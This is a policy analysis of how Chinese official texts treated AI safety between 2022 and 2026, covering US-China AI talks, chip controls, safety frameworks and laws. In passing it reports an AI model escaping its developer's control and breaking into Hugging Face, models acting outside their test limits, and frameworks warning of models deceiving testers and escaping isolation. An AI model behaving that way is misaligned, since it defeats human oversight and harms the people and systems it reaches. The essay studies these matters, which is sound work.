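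Similarly, in the keynote, Xi asked countries to keep AI under human control and then immediately urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) calls this a longstanding Chinese complaint and sets it against the American restrictions on advanced technology. The Chinese paragraph contains *anquan* five times. The first two uses concern safe and controllable AI, and the other three concern the security of states, so a count of the word would record five expressions of concern about AI safety where there are two. The spiral model would lead one to expect Xi to call warnings about AI an American pretext, but he did not, and he kept the two subjects in separate sentences.

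Chen repeated the complaint in his fourth risk, accusing leading countries of using "national security" as cover for technology controls. But he also extended national security to rumours, personal data, industrial standards and biased algorithms, which makes his concept about as broad as the one he and Xi objected to in others.

The remedies also overlap. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, faster lawmaking on AI, and more research into computing chips and software. Xi's formula of monitoring and early warning can justify the platform. Its operators could use it to watch for a model that breaks out of a test, but also for foreign propaganda, leaked data or an intrusion into the power grid. Chip research reduces dependence on American suppliers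 but does nothing to keep a powerful model under human control. An official can therefore report progress on AI *anquan* while working only on the part of the problem that concerns the United States.

The commentary in the CAC's journal uses the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face both to warn that AI can escape its makers and to present Chinese AI as the safer choice. It says OpenAI admitted that the culprit was its own GPT-5.6 Sol model, which had gone out of control (失控). Here 失控 means loss of control in the full sense. In the journal's version, Hugging Face then turned to American closed models, which refused to help because of rigid safety mechanisms, and resolved the crisis with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

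## Chinese answers to American proposals for talks and a slowdown

After American and Chinese officials meet, each government usually publishes its own account, and the differences show what each side wanted to stress or leave out. The meetings also show more directly than Xi's speeches to the world how Chinese official language reacts to the United States, because Chinese officials have to answer a specific American complaint or proposal. Between May 2024 and November 2026, the two governments discussed AI under two American presidents, while Washington repeatedly revised the chip controls.

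### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, a month after BIS tightened the chip controls for the second time. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the CAC.

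Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts, headed by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject on which cooperation could steady the whole relationship. If so, China's attendance is better evidence of its concern for relations with Washington than of its concern over AI.

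Both governments called the talks constructive. The Americans said that open channels on AI risk and safety were part of managing competition responsibly. They also said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI, and said they had objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI sector. According to Geopolitechs, that objection covered the chip controls.

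Chinese officials attended the talks despite the export controls and protested against the controls there. They did not publicly ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. Both sides said they were interested in continuing, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest.

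### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to keep any decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. A Chinese account, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), also attributes the agreement to both presidents and calls it a milestone. Geopolitechs describes it as the first time the two countries' leaders formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike.

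The nuclear statement was a real agreement, but it required little of Beijing. It covers only one military decision and does not limit how anyone builds or tests advanced models. Chinese officials had also been calling for human control of AI in general since 2021. BIS announced its third round of chip controls about two weeks after the Lima meeting, but the Fudan researchers still cited the statement approvingly in 2026.

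The Geneva talks had no second round. The Fudan researchers write that the mechanism stalled after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue told The Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the new administration took a more laissez-faire view and did not seem interested. The lack of talks in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the H20 restriction, or any other chip rule, had made Beijing unwilling to talk.

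### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump made a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives his answer in two paragraphs. Guo called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to promote the development of AI and improve its governance. He did not name any danger or mention chips.

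The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, so the American account comes from television interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but said it was hard to introduce them while the two countries were competing.

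Bessent's choice of threat was convenient for both governments. As the Fudan researchers point out, it shifted the conversation from what the two states might do to each other to a danger they shared. China had warned in its own diplomatic texts since 2023 about terrorists using AI, so Beijing could agree without adopting an American position.

American officials gave conflicting accounts of how far the meeting had dealt with chips. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not a major topic. Trump first said the subject had not come up, then said that it had and that "something could happen". During the visit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each.

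China agreed to resume talks on AI while Washington was loosening the controls, the opposite of what the deterrence model predicts. But the loosening had little practical effect at the time, because Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s to Chinese companies.

Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but by May 2026 the two countries' trade teams were coordinating discussions on AI, according to Reuters reporting cited by researchers at Fudan University. The researchers therefore expected the new dialogue to focus more on trade and export controls. They called chips the most "readily verifiable" test of whether both sides were sincere about AI talks, and predicted that China would not accept conditional licences in place of fair market access. They are academics, not officials, but they linked safety talks to chips more openly than the Foreign Ministry did.

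### Bessent's explanation for the talks

Bessent attributed the talks to the American lead in AI. In the CNBC interview, which Geopolitechs transcribes, he called the United States the "undisputed leader" in AI and described the Chinese as "substantially behind us", though with a very advanced industry. The Fudan researchers quote a more direct version, in which he said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He added that this lead was also why China was interested in guardrails.

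Bessent could speak with authority about why the Trump administration felt able to negotiate, but his account of Beijing's motives was a guess that flattered his own government. That account resembles the deterrence model, since it implies that China negotiates when it is weak and that Washington should therefore keep it behind.

The United States led China in AI in May 2026, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. The Fudan researchers cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that in March the top American model outperformed the top Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. American companies had released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said the best Chinese models were only months behind. But private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States,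 so an American lead is not necessarily a result of the chip controls.

The timing of the talks is a bigger problem for Bessent's explanation. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the two countries met in Geneva, and in 2025, when they held no talks on AI, so its lead alone cannot explain why the talks stopped and started again.

American officials told The Times that the revival came instead from alarm in both capitals over Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model. This explanation fits the timing much better than Bessent's but does not fully refute his, because Mythos was both dangerous and American. Chinese leaders may have feared what such a model could do in anyone's hands, or feared not having one. An essay by China's minister of state security that September suggests that at least the second fear was present.

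Chinese commentators also presented the other side's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and analysts attributed Washington's wish for talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China signed up 28 partner countries at that month's WAIC. Neither side gave evidence of what the other government's leaders had actually discussed.

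The best test of Bessent's account of Beijing's motives would be records of the Chinese leadership's deliberations, but these are unlikely to become public soon. A more practical test is how Beijing behaves as the gap changes. His account would look right if Beijing lost interest in guardrails once its models had caught up, and would be wrong if it kept negotiating from a position of equality or strength. The Geneva talks somewhat support his view, since China was behind then too, but there has not yet been a case in which China was clearly ahead.

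### The Washington summit of September 2026

Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, met Bessent and Greer in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi began a state visit to Washington. According to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the planned AI talks would be the first of Trump's presidency. China Daily's report on the New York meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade. Its last sentence says only that the two sides "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

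Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent used the meeting to work on a channel for AI emergencies. The White House announced the resulting agreement late on 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit, and Xinhua published *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) the next day. The two texts agree on the substance but use different names for the technology.

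| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence", a term it said both sides had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Emergencies | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

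"Super intelligence" was Trump's new preferred name for AI in general. Researchers use it only for a system far more capable than any human. If Chinese officials agreed to use Trump's term, Xinhua did not use it. The difference in wording matters little for policy, but it is a reason not to treat an American fact sheet as a record of what Beijing accepted.

The channel for incidents was the most practical result. If an AI escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign computers, the attack could look like the work of the developer's government, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. China's 2025 Action Plan had already called for countries to share threat information and develop ways to respond to emergencies, so the idea had both Chinese and American sources. But Berkowitz notes that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what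 they would tell each other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it.

Xinhua's text contains nothing about chips. Björn Jerdén, of the Swedish National China Centre, thinks Xi went to Washington partly to get the US to ease its technology restrictions. In Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026), *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0*, he observes that the two sides announced no easing. If Beijing meant to trade cooperation on AI safety for chips, it cooperated without getting them. It may still have hoped to get them later, since the leaders planned to meet twice more that year.

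Two days after Xi's visit was announced as a success, a foreign journalist in Beijing asked whether China was changing its position. The journalist said that China had wanted broad governance through many countries, while the new mechanism seemed to reflect the narrower American approach of safety and alerts between particular parties. According to a Chinese-language report by the Russian news agency Sputnik, Guo answered that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and that it was willing to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua adds that he described such talks as part of building "constructive strategic stability", Beijing's phrase for the overall relationship between the two countries.

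The journalist's point was fair, because a two-country alert system is closer to what Washington wanted than to Xi's initiative. But Beijing added the channel to its existing programme without giving anything up. Guo's answer also supports Geopolitechs' view of the Geneva talks, that China values AI dialogue partly because it helps relations with Washington.

### The Shenzhen meeting and a new chip rule

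Trump and Xi next met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the new American rule tightening controls on remote access to chips took effect. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the meeting as warm despite the friction over chips.

Nine days earlier, Bessent had described Washington's aims for the dialogue in a speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Another aim was to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Chinese texts have also called for testing and human control since at least 2023.

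Just before the summit, Beijing complained about a different part of American policy. On 16 November a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries. According to Yicai, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive" circles in AI. The ministry had been making this objection in similar words since 2022. Mao added that the Chinese and American governments were in contact about the leaders' meeting.

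Xi asked the two countries to coordinate in preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, according to the Foreign Ministry's account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The account describes no specific mechanism for this. It uses the term "super intelligence" in reporting Trump's remarks.

Bessent's version was more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. Trump was vaguer, telling NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders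 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a joint text, Bessent's account is good evidence of what Washington believed it had obtained, but weaker evidence of what Xi had promised.

Xi still called for coordination in Shenzhen after the remote-access rule, which is not the response the simple spiral model predicts. But he had other reasons to be agreeable, including his role as host of a major summit and a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027. The new chip rule did not stop the conversation within days, though it could still have a slower effect.

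### Amodei's call for a slowdown

China was much more hostile when an American proposed slowing AI down. On the weekend of 12–13 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). That summer, models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot, had acted outside the limits of their tests.

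ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But his plan also called for the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping the restrictions on advanced chips. These aims are consistent from an American point of view, because a leader can risk slowing down only if its rival is not about to overtake it. To Beijing, though, cooperating would mean helping to preserve the American lead.

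The Foreign Ministry responded on Monday 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI and served nobody's interest. The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, said that Amodei's remarks were "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called them a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

Officials and editors in Beijing also had reason to see Amodei's September essay as part of a hostile campaign by his company. The company restricts access to its models in China, and in May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, it had published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in the export controls to build models only months behind American ones.

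His proposal was never an offer from the American government. Trump also rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States. Beijing therefore gave up little by refusing, and its refusal is weak evidence of how Chinese officials would have answered a formal proposal.

### Rejecting the slowdown without denying the risk

"Fearmongering" is the only word in the ministry's reply that bears on whether AI is dangerous. The other two terms, "confrontation" and "vicious competition", are about how countries treat each other. The spiral model predicts that leaders under pressure will dismiss the other side's warnings as a trick, and "fearmongering" comes closer to this than Xi's speeches do. However, the ministry did not say that loss of control was impossible or that safety measures were unnecessary.

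On the day of the ministry's reply, TC260 published the third version of its safety framework, with its warnings about models that deceive their testers and break out of isolation. Eleven days later in Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump continued to dismiss fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Chinese government would probably not have published the framework or agreed to a channel for AI incidents if it denied the risk.

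Beijing rejected the proposed remedy, a slowdown, and the chip controls are only one possible reason. Chinese leaders may have objected to the terms, under which China would slow down while the United States kept it short of computing power. Or they may oppose any slowdown, because they expect AI to revive the economy and think good safety measures make fast development possible. Xi's comparison of AI to a galloping horse and Ding Xuexiang's remark about brakes point to the second explanation. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, similarly reported that week that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate is about whether it could threaten humanity.

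Chinese experts and former officials were more open to cooperation than the ministry's reply suggests, though not necessarily to a slowdown. The day after that reply, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told an official defence forum in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing and that AI was an area where the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue. As a retired diplomat, he could say this without committing the government, but the audience would have known that he was close to the government.

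Specialists had already been discussing what such cooperation could include. AI Safety in China's survey of Chinese reactions to the new dialogue quotes an expert at Tsinghua University who called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommended narrow projects where both countries clearly share a risk, such as exchanges on testing models, simulated AI crises, and a way to report incidents. She also warned that one side might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. An agreed slowdown would need the kind of broad framework she thought unrealistic, though she was not discussing Amodei's essay.

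An argument for slowing down had also come from inside the Chinese establishment. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, had warned that summer against rushing to deploy the technology. His warning is close to Amodei's reasoning about the race, but without Amodei's conclusion that the United States should hold China back.

A proposal that treated both countries alike would help distinguish between the two explanations for Beijing's refusal. If Chinese officials also rejected a slowdown that came with relief from the chip controls, or one proposed by a third country, they would be objecting to slowing down itself. By late November 2026 neither government had made such a proposal, and Bessent was still saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

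## Whether attention to AI safety rose or fell

Chinese official attention to AI safety rose between October 2022 and late 2026. Higher-ranking officials began to speak about extreme dangers, and technical documents described those dangers in much more detail. The law changed far less, and officials also promoted AI development harder over the same period.

### Four measures of attention

Rank is the authority of the person or body behind a text, from state think tanks at the bottom to the party's Central Committee at the top. Specificity is how precisely a text describes a catastrophic danger. A vague phrase such as "risks and challenges" scores low, a named danger such as loss of control scores higher, and an account of how the danger would arise, such as a model copying itself to other computers, scores highest.

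A text's binding force depends on whether anyone in China has to act against such a danger, and on the consequences of not doing so. Its weight is the importance it gives to safety compared with AI development. The text's length, the order of its points and any stated priorities help to show its weight.

The table applies the four measures to the main texts. The grades are rough judgements.

| Text | Rank | Specificity | Binding force | Weight relative to development |
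|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI plan, July 2017 | State Council | Low: "robot alienation", undefined | Tasks for ministries | Low: mainly a plan for growth |
| Ethics paper for the UN, November 2022 | Foreign Ministry | Low: human control, but not how it might fail | None | High: a paper about governance |
| Generative AI rules, July 2023 | CAC and six other departments | None | Duties for companies | Lower than in the draft |
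| Security Council statement, July 2023 | UN ambassador | Medium: "risks beyond human control" | None | Fairly high |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi | Low: human control and terrorist misuse | None | Medium: safety beside equal access |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Central Committee | Low: no danger named | An order to officials | Low: half a sentence |
| TC260 framework 1.0, September 2024 | Standards committee | High: self-copying AI, weapons | None | Medium: "equal emphasis", but innovation a priority |
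| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi | Low: "unprecedented risks" | Instructions to officials | Low: one paragraph near the end |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Government-backed conference | Low: more on procedures than dangers | None | Low: mainly one point of 13 |
| Cybersecurity Law revision, October 2025 | Legislature | Low: "risk monitoring" | Tasks for the state | Medium: support and oversight in one article |
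| WAIC keynote, July 2026 | Xi | Medium: "loss of control", unexplained | None | Medium: second of four points |
| TC260 framework 3.0, September 2026 | Standards committee | High: deception, escape from tests, self-improvement | None | Medium: innovation the "first priority" |

No text in the table combines a high-ranking author, a detailed description of a danger and a duty for companies. Part of the reason is that Party leaders issue short, general instructions and leave the details to specialists, who can be specific because their framework is not binding. The two clearest increases, in rank and in specificity, therefore happened mostly in different documents.

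The rank of the officials who spoke about AI safety rose gradually. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 about "red lines" that AI must not cross. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for human control of AI two months later. Xi did not speak of AI "loss of control" until 2026, three years after his UN ambassador had raised the danger.

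One high-ranking text was more specific, though only about chemical weapons. On 27 November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". In *AI Safety in China #24*, Concordia AI says it believes this was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that danger. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may have wanted to publicise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted.

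The measures of attention sometimes moved in opposite directions. Binding force fell in July 2023, when the CAC softened its rules on generative AI, but specificity rose five days later with a speech by China's UN ambassador. The 2025 Action Plan covered human control less than the 2023 initiative did, while TC260 was writing more about it.

The weight given to safety relative to development is the hardest measure to judge because both received more attention. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, China increasingly treated AI as an engine of growth and also began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risk. Xi repeated his call for human control at the Washington summit in September 2026, but Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written before the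 summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

### What researchers have counted

There seems to be no systematic count of Chinese official statements on AI safety since 2022. The closest is Wasil and Durgin's June 2024 study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They searched for Chinese statements using the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI), then related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized statements by officials and by senior academics who advise the government, and searched for US statements in a similar way. They concluded that experts in both countries worried about AI systems escaping human control and about intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

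The study shows that such concern existed in China by mid-2024, but not whether it was growing. Wasil and Durgin did not count statements or compare years, and they say their approach was neither systematic nor comprehensive. They also looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats, so they could not have detected indifference. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety that they print, four come from scholars and three from a single TC260 document on generative AI. Two of those three are about political content.

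Concordia AI has better numbers, but they measure research rather than official language. It has published reports on the state of AI safety in China since October 2023, most recently on 14 July 2026, according to AI Safety in China. For the May 2024 edition, it collected papers on frontier AI safety with substantial Chinese authorship, excluding work on smaller models. It found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that.

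The number of Chinese AI safety papers kept growing. Concordia AI's database held more than 700 by November 2025, or about 22 a month since April 2023, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the database's monthly counts as about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. These figures suggest roughly a ninefold increase in three years. They do not show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research grew, because AI research as a whole was also expanding.

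Research output is also a poor guide to official attention, because the two did not rise at the same time. Concordia AI found in May 2024 that top leaders had not publicly given AI safety any higher priority since October 2023, while the number of papers was more than doubling. The government had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months. Its main annual report in March 2024 introduced an "AI+" programme to spread the technology through the economy, and Concordia AI saw little focus on safety in it. In July 2024 the Central Committee included AI safety in its Third Plenum decision.

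### Why word counts mislead

Counting how often officials use *anquan* (安全) is an unreliable way to measure their attention to AI safety. The word covers political content, cybersecurity and chip supplies as well as dangerous AI, and the count can rise just because the government publishes more about AI every year.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of official AI texts | 100,000 characters | 400,000 characters |
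| Uses of *anquan* | 200 | 600 |
| of which about political content | 150 | 360 |
| of which about cybersecurity and supplies | 40 | 200 |
| of which about dangerous AI | 10 | 40 |
| Uses of *anquan* per 10,000 characters | 20 | 15 |
| Uses about dangerous AI per 10,000 characters | 1 | 1 |

Total uses of the word tripled, but uses relative to the length of the texts fell by a quarter. Mentions of dangerous AI, counted by reading each passage, quadrupled but made up the same share of official output. All three results are arithmetically correct, but only the last measures attention to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers.

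Counts of the word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", can mislead. In an essay for a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees, the science minister, Yin Hejun, endorsed the idea that "development is the greatest security". A word count would record this as concern for *anquan*, although Yin was using the word to argue for development. Sorting the uses by hand is better, but many passages are unclear even to specialists. Concordia AI translates the word as "safety/security" where it cannot tell which is meant.

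Even a perfectly sorted count of mentions would give the clause in the Third Plenum decision the same weight as a line in a city's plan for subsidising AI companies. Comparing successive versions of one document avoids much of this problem, so the growing detail in TC260's frameworks is better evidence than any total.

### The delayed AI law

The record is weakest on binding force, and the clearest example is that China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in June 2023, but the legislature's next two planning documents did not mention it directly. Legislative plans for 2025 suggested no rush to pass it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified law as too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly, and one said conditions were "not ripe".

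Legal scholars have become bolder, and three groups have drafted their own AI laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads one group, has called for a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatened human survival. He wants strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. His proposal implies that the government has no such explicit power now. In 2026 Zhou's institute outlined a new version of its draft that would require developers to guard against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

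The law may have been delayed for reasons other than official indifference to these dangers. A comprehensive law would also have to cover issues such as the ownership of AI-generated content, and Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs such a law yet. Still, the most detailed proposals for binding rules on extreme risks have come from scholars, and the legislature has not adopted them.

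### Rules that did pass

In October 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article creates no duties for developers because it belongs to a chapter on "support and promotion", which describes what the state will encourage. AI Safety in China describes the article as a policy signal that addresses no specific AI risk.

The guidelines on AI agents of May 2026 are more concrete. The Straits Times reports that the CAC and other departments told developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in and block improper behaviour by agents, and to recover from the damage. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws, so the phrase seems to mean agents going wrong while doing a job, a narrower danger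 than AI escaping human control altogether.

 Chinese departmental guidelines usually carry no penalties of their own, though regulators can refer to them when they enforce existing law.

A regulation on ethics reviews may reach further because it covers research, which the CAC's 2023 rules had largely exempted. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions ordered universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they begin. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that exception. Some high-risk projects need an additional review by experts. Reviewers could in principle identify a dangerous model before its release, but their ability to do so depends heavily on standards for assessing risk, which Concordia AI says two state-linked institutes were still planning to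 write.

Other binding rules dealt with more familiar harms. Eight days after the ethics regulation, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions that banned virtual partners for minors. In autumn 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that makes providers of software-based AI services liable for harm only if they were at fault. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya 2026) adds that, under the official commentary, developers and providers are expected to take more care as their systems become more autonomous. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts can impose it only after harm has occurred.

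Chinese companies publish little about the safety of their models. China Economic Review (2026) reports on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The developers had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of the models, and had done so by launch for only nine. They may have run tests privately, and a five-year total does not show whether disclosure is improving. But the low count suggests that official warnings have not yet made openness about safety normal.

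### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

Sceptics can find support in the state's own research. On 24 November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a report that ranked AI risks by how urgently they needed governance, based on the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology behind it. The report rated loss of control of a human-level AI a "medium-low priority". CAICT considered the potential harm very severe, but the event unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher, as a medium priority, because they already happen, although they do less harm.

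The ranking is more than one analyst's opinion, since the report's four authors have ties to CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and an industry alliance, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. CAICT acknowledged that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because CAICT's president had publicly warned about them.

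CAICT's method gives a low rank to any disaster that has never happened, because such a disaster scores low on two of the three criteria. This is sensible for harms a government can repair afterwards, but not for irreversible ones, because it may be too late to prepare once the likelihood has risen. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation. By its own criteria, the priority of such disasters should also have risen after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

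CAICT's attention to extreme risks has risen and fallen. In November 2023 it warned that losing control of large models could be catastrophic. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity. An update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, when models make things up. On 10 February 2026, CAICT released a new benchmark that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks.

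### Safety as political control

The China Media Project objects more broadly that the party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do about AI, whatever they sincerely believe, and that official "AI safety" therefore protects the regime first. Its main evidence is the generative AI standard of November 2025, which puts political content first.

The Chinese companies' safety pledge of December 2024 had given Western observers hope. The China Media Project found that ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to the standard, and concluded that the standard probably shows what those companies mean by safety. It then tested three approved chatbots by asking for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots named no programmes and praised the government's cultural policy. Alibaba's suggested some, but also recommended government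 initiatives. Zhipu's chatbot answered a question about Taiwan's democratization by saying that no such process existed.

This is strong evidence about which rules are binding. An earlier version of the standard, from February 2024, required developers to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96% of the samples had to comply with the content rules. The same document mentioned long-term risks such as deception, but Concordia AI found no concrete measures to address them. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 study that found that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

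However, the China Media Project's argument is about what Chinese regulators care about most, not whether their other concerns have grown. Content control already dominated the rules in 2022, when official texts contained almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The TC260 frameworks and the agent guidelines suggest that attention to other dangers has since risen from very little, even if content control still comes first. The China Media Project accepts that some of the standard's 31 risks match international ones and that talks on catastrophic risk are worthwhile.

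### MIRI's favourable signals

The most optimistic collection of evidence is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI. The memo presents twelve items as signs that China wants to coordinate on AI, including Xi's 2026 keynote, Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos, the ambassador's call for a stop button and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

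Seven of the twelve items are statements or agreements by the Chinese state, and they support the finding that AI safety rose in rank. Most of the other five are scholars' views. One scholar, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears in four of the twelve items.

MIRI chose its items because they were encouraging, so the memo is not evidence of how typical they are. It quotes the ambassador's 2023 speech but omits the accusation of "technological hegemony" that followed. MIRI begins the memo by saying that China has "consistently" shown willingness to engage since at least 2017, so it does not claim that Chinese interest has grown.

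MIRI's seven official items were all either aimed at foreign audiences or agreements with foreign governments. MIRI left out the Third Plenum decision and the April 2025 Politburo session, which are better evidence because the party addressed them to its own officials. The China Media Project relied on a domestic standard that companies must meet. The two groups reached opposite impressions partly because they read different kinds of text.

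A change to China's existing registration system would count as evidence for both. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng suggested that regulators could use the system's safety assessments to make developers check whether a model helps people build biological weapons.

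## Whether the chip controls explain the change

Chinese officials said more about dangerous AI while the chip controls were in force, but at least five other developments in the same years could explain the increase. Each should have affected the official texts differently.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A fact that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| A cycle of confidence (Singer and Sheehan) | Looser rules when China feels behind, tighter ones when it feels strong | Officials began to write about loss of control while the rules were loose |
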